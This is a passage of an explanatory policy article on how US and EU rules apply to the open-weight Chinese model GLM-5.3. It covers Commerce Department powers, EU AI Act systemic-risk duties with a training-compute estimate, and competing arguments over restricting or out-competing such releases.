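American companies' models face more scrutiny before release. The US government now reviews frontier models as part of their release, according to WIRED's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, and in August it was developing a framework for the risks of AI's growing cyber capabilities. It had not decided how to treat open models. On the day GLM-5.3 launched, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them.

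The US government could act against Chinese models without a new law. The Commerce Department can ban transactions in Chinese technology that it considers a threat to national security. It used the same power in 2024 to stop sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar order could stop American hosts from serving GLM-5.3, and perhaps Hugging Face from distributing it, but people could still get the weights from Chinese sites or from anyone who already had a copy.

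CAISI tests models but has no power to restrict them, so its September assessment could not trigger such an order by itself. No federal restriction on GLM-5.3 appears to have followed by early December.

The assessment might have been more useful if it had come sooner. Remler complained in June that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release, and recommended a 72-hour deadline. If CAISI had met that deadline after the August 14 launch, defenders would have had its findings 11 days before the weights came out. Three days is too short for a full assessment, but probably long enough for one important test, such as ExploitBench.

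### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Offering the weights for download counts as putting a model on the market, so the Act covers Z.ai's release on Hugging Face.

The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators. GLM-5.2 could qualify because it has an MIT licence. GLM-5.3 probably can't, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences with special terms for users above a certain size, and Z.ai's licence requires very large cloud companies to pass a security review.

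The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", with no exemption for open-source models. The developer must test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

A standard estimate of training compute multiplies six operations by the number of parameters used for each token and the number of training tokens. Z.ai reported training GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, with 40 billion parameters in use at a time. The estimate is therefore 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion, or about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly two-thirds of the threshold. Later training, up to and including GLM-5.3's, adds to this total. If it added about half as much again, GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold, which is plausible given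 how much Z.ai put into post-training. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities, and GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits would be a good argument for doing so.

The Act does not require companies to get permission before releasing a model, even one with systemic risk. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, 12 days before the GLM-5.3 launch. It can demand information, test models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, €15 million would be around an eighth of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

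### Should governments restrict such releases?

Remler argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, however far they trail American ones. On this view, a four-month lag is little comfort if GLM-5.3 can already break into real software. Remler also fears that foreign companies will come to depend on technology that the Chinese Communist Party can influence, and sees China's AI rules more as "an instrument of political control" than as safety measures.

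His six recommendations are milder than this diagnosis, and none would ban a model. They call for faster assessments, security alerts, secret testing, and good practice for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. The proposal for cloud companies seems the most useful for GLM-5.3, since so many people will run it through a host.

The opposing case is partly about who controls AI. China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), an opinion piece in a state newspaper, supports open models because they keep AI from remaining "in the hands of corporate tech giants". The newspaper has an interest in promoting Chinese models, but many Americans also support open weights. Willison writes that almost every big name in AI signed public letters in July about open weights and American leadership. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, founded an alliance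 to promote open AI for cybersecurity.

Thompson wants the United States to compete with Chinese models instead of restricting them. He proposes a law to stop American AI companies from forbidding distillation, the training of a new model on an existing model's answers. Developers of open American models could then train them on the answers of the best closed models, and users would have less reason to choose Chinese models.

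This would help with Remler's fear of dependence on China, but it would do nothing about misuse, because an American open-weight model as good at exploits as GLM-5.3 would be just as useful to a criminal. A ban on Chinese models alone has the same weakness, and it would mainly restrict law-abiding users, including small defensive teams.

Only China could have imposed a restriction on GLM-5.3 aimed at attackers, because it would have to take effect in the developer's country before the weights were public. China's draft export rules show that the government shares the concern about AI-driven attacks, but they would grant new open-source releases a licence almost immediately. Unless the final list changes that, Z.ai will still decide largely for itself whether its next model is safe to release.
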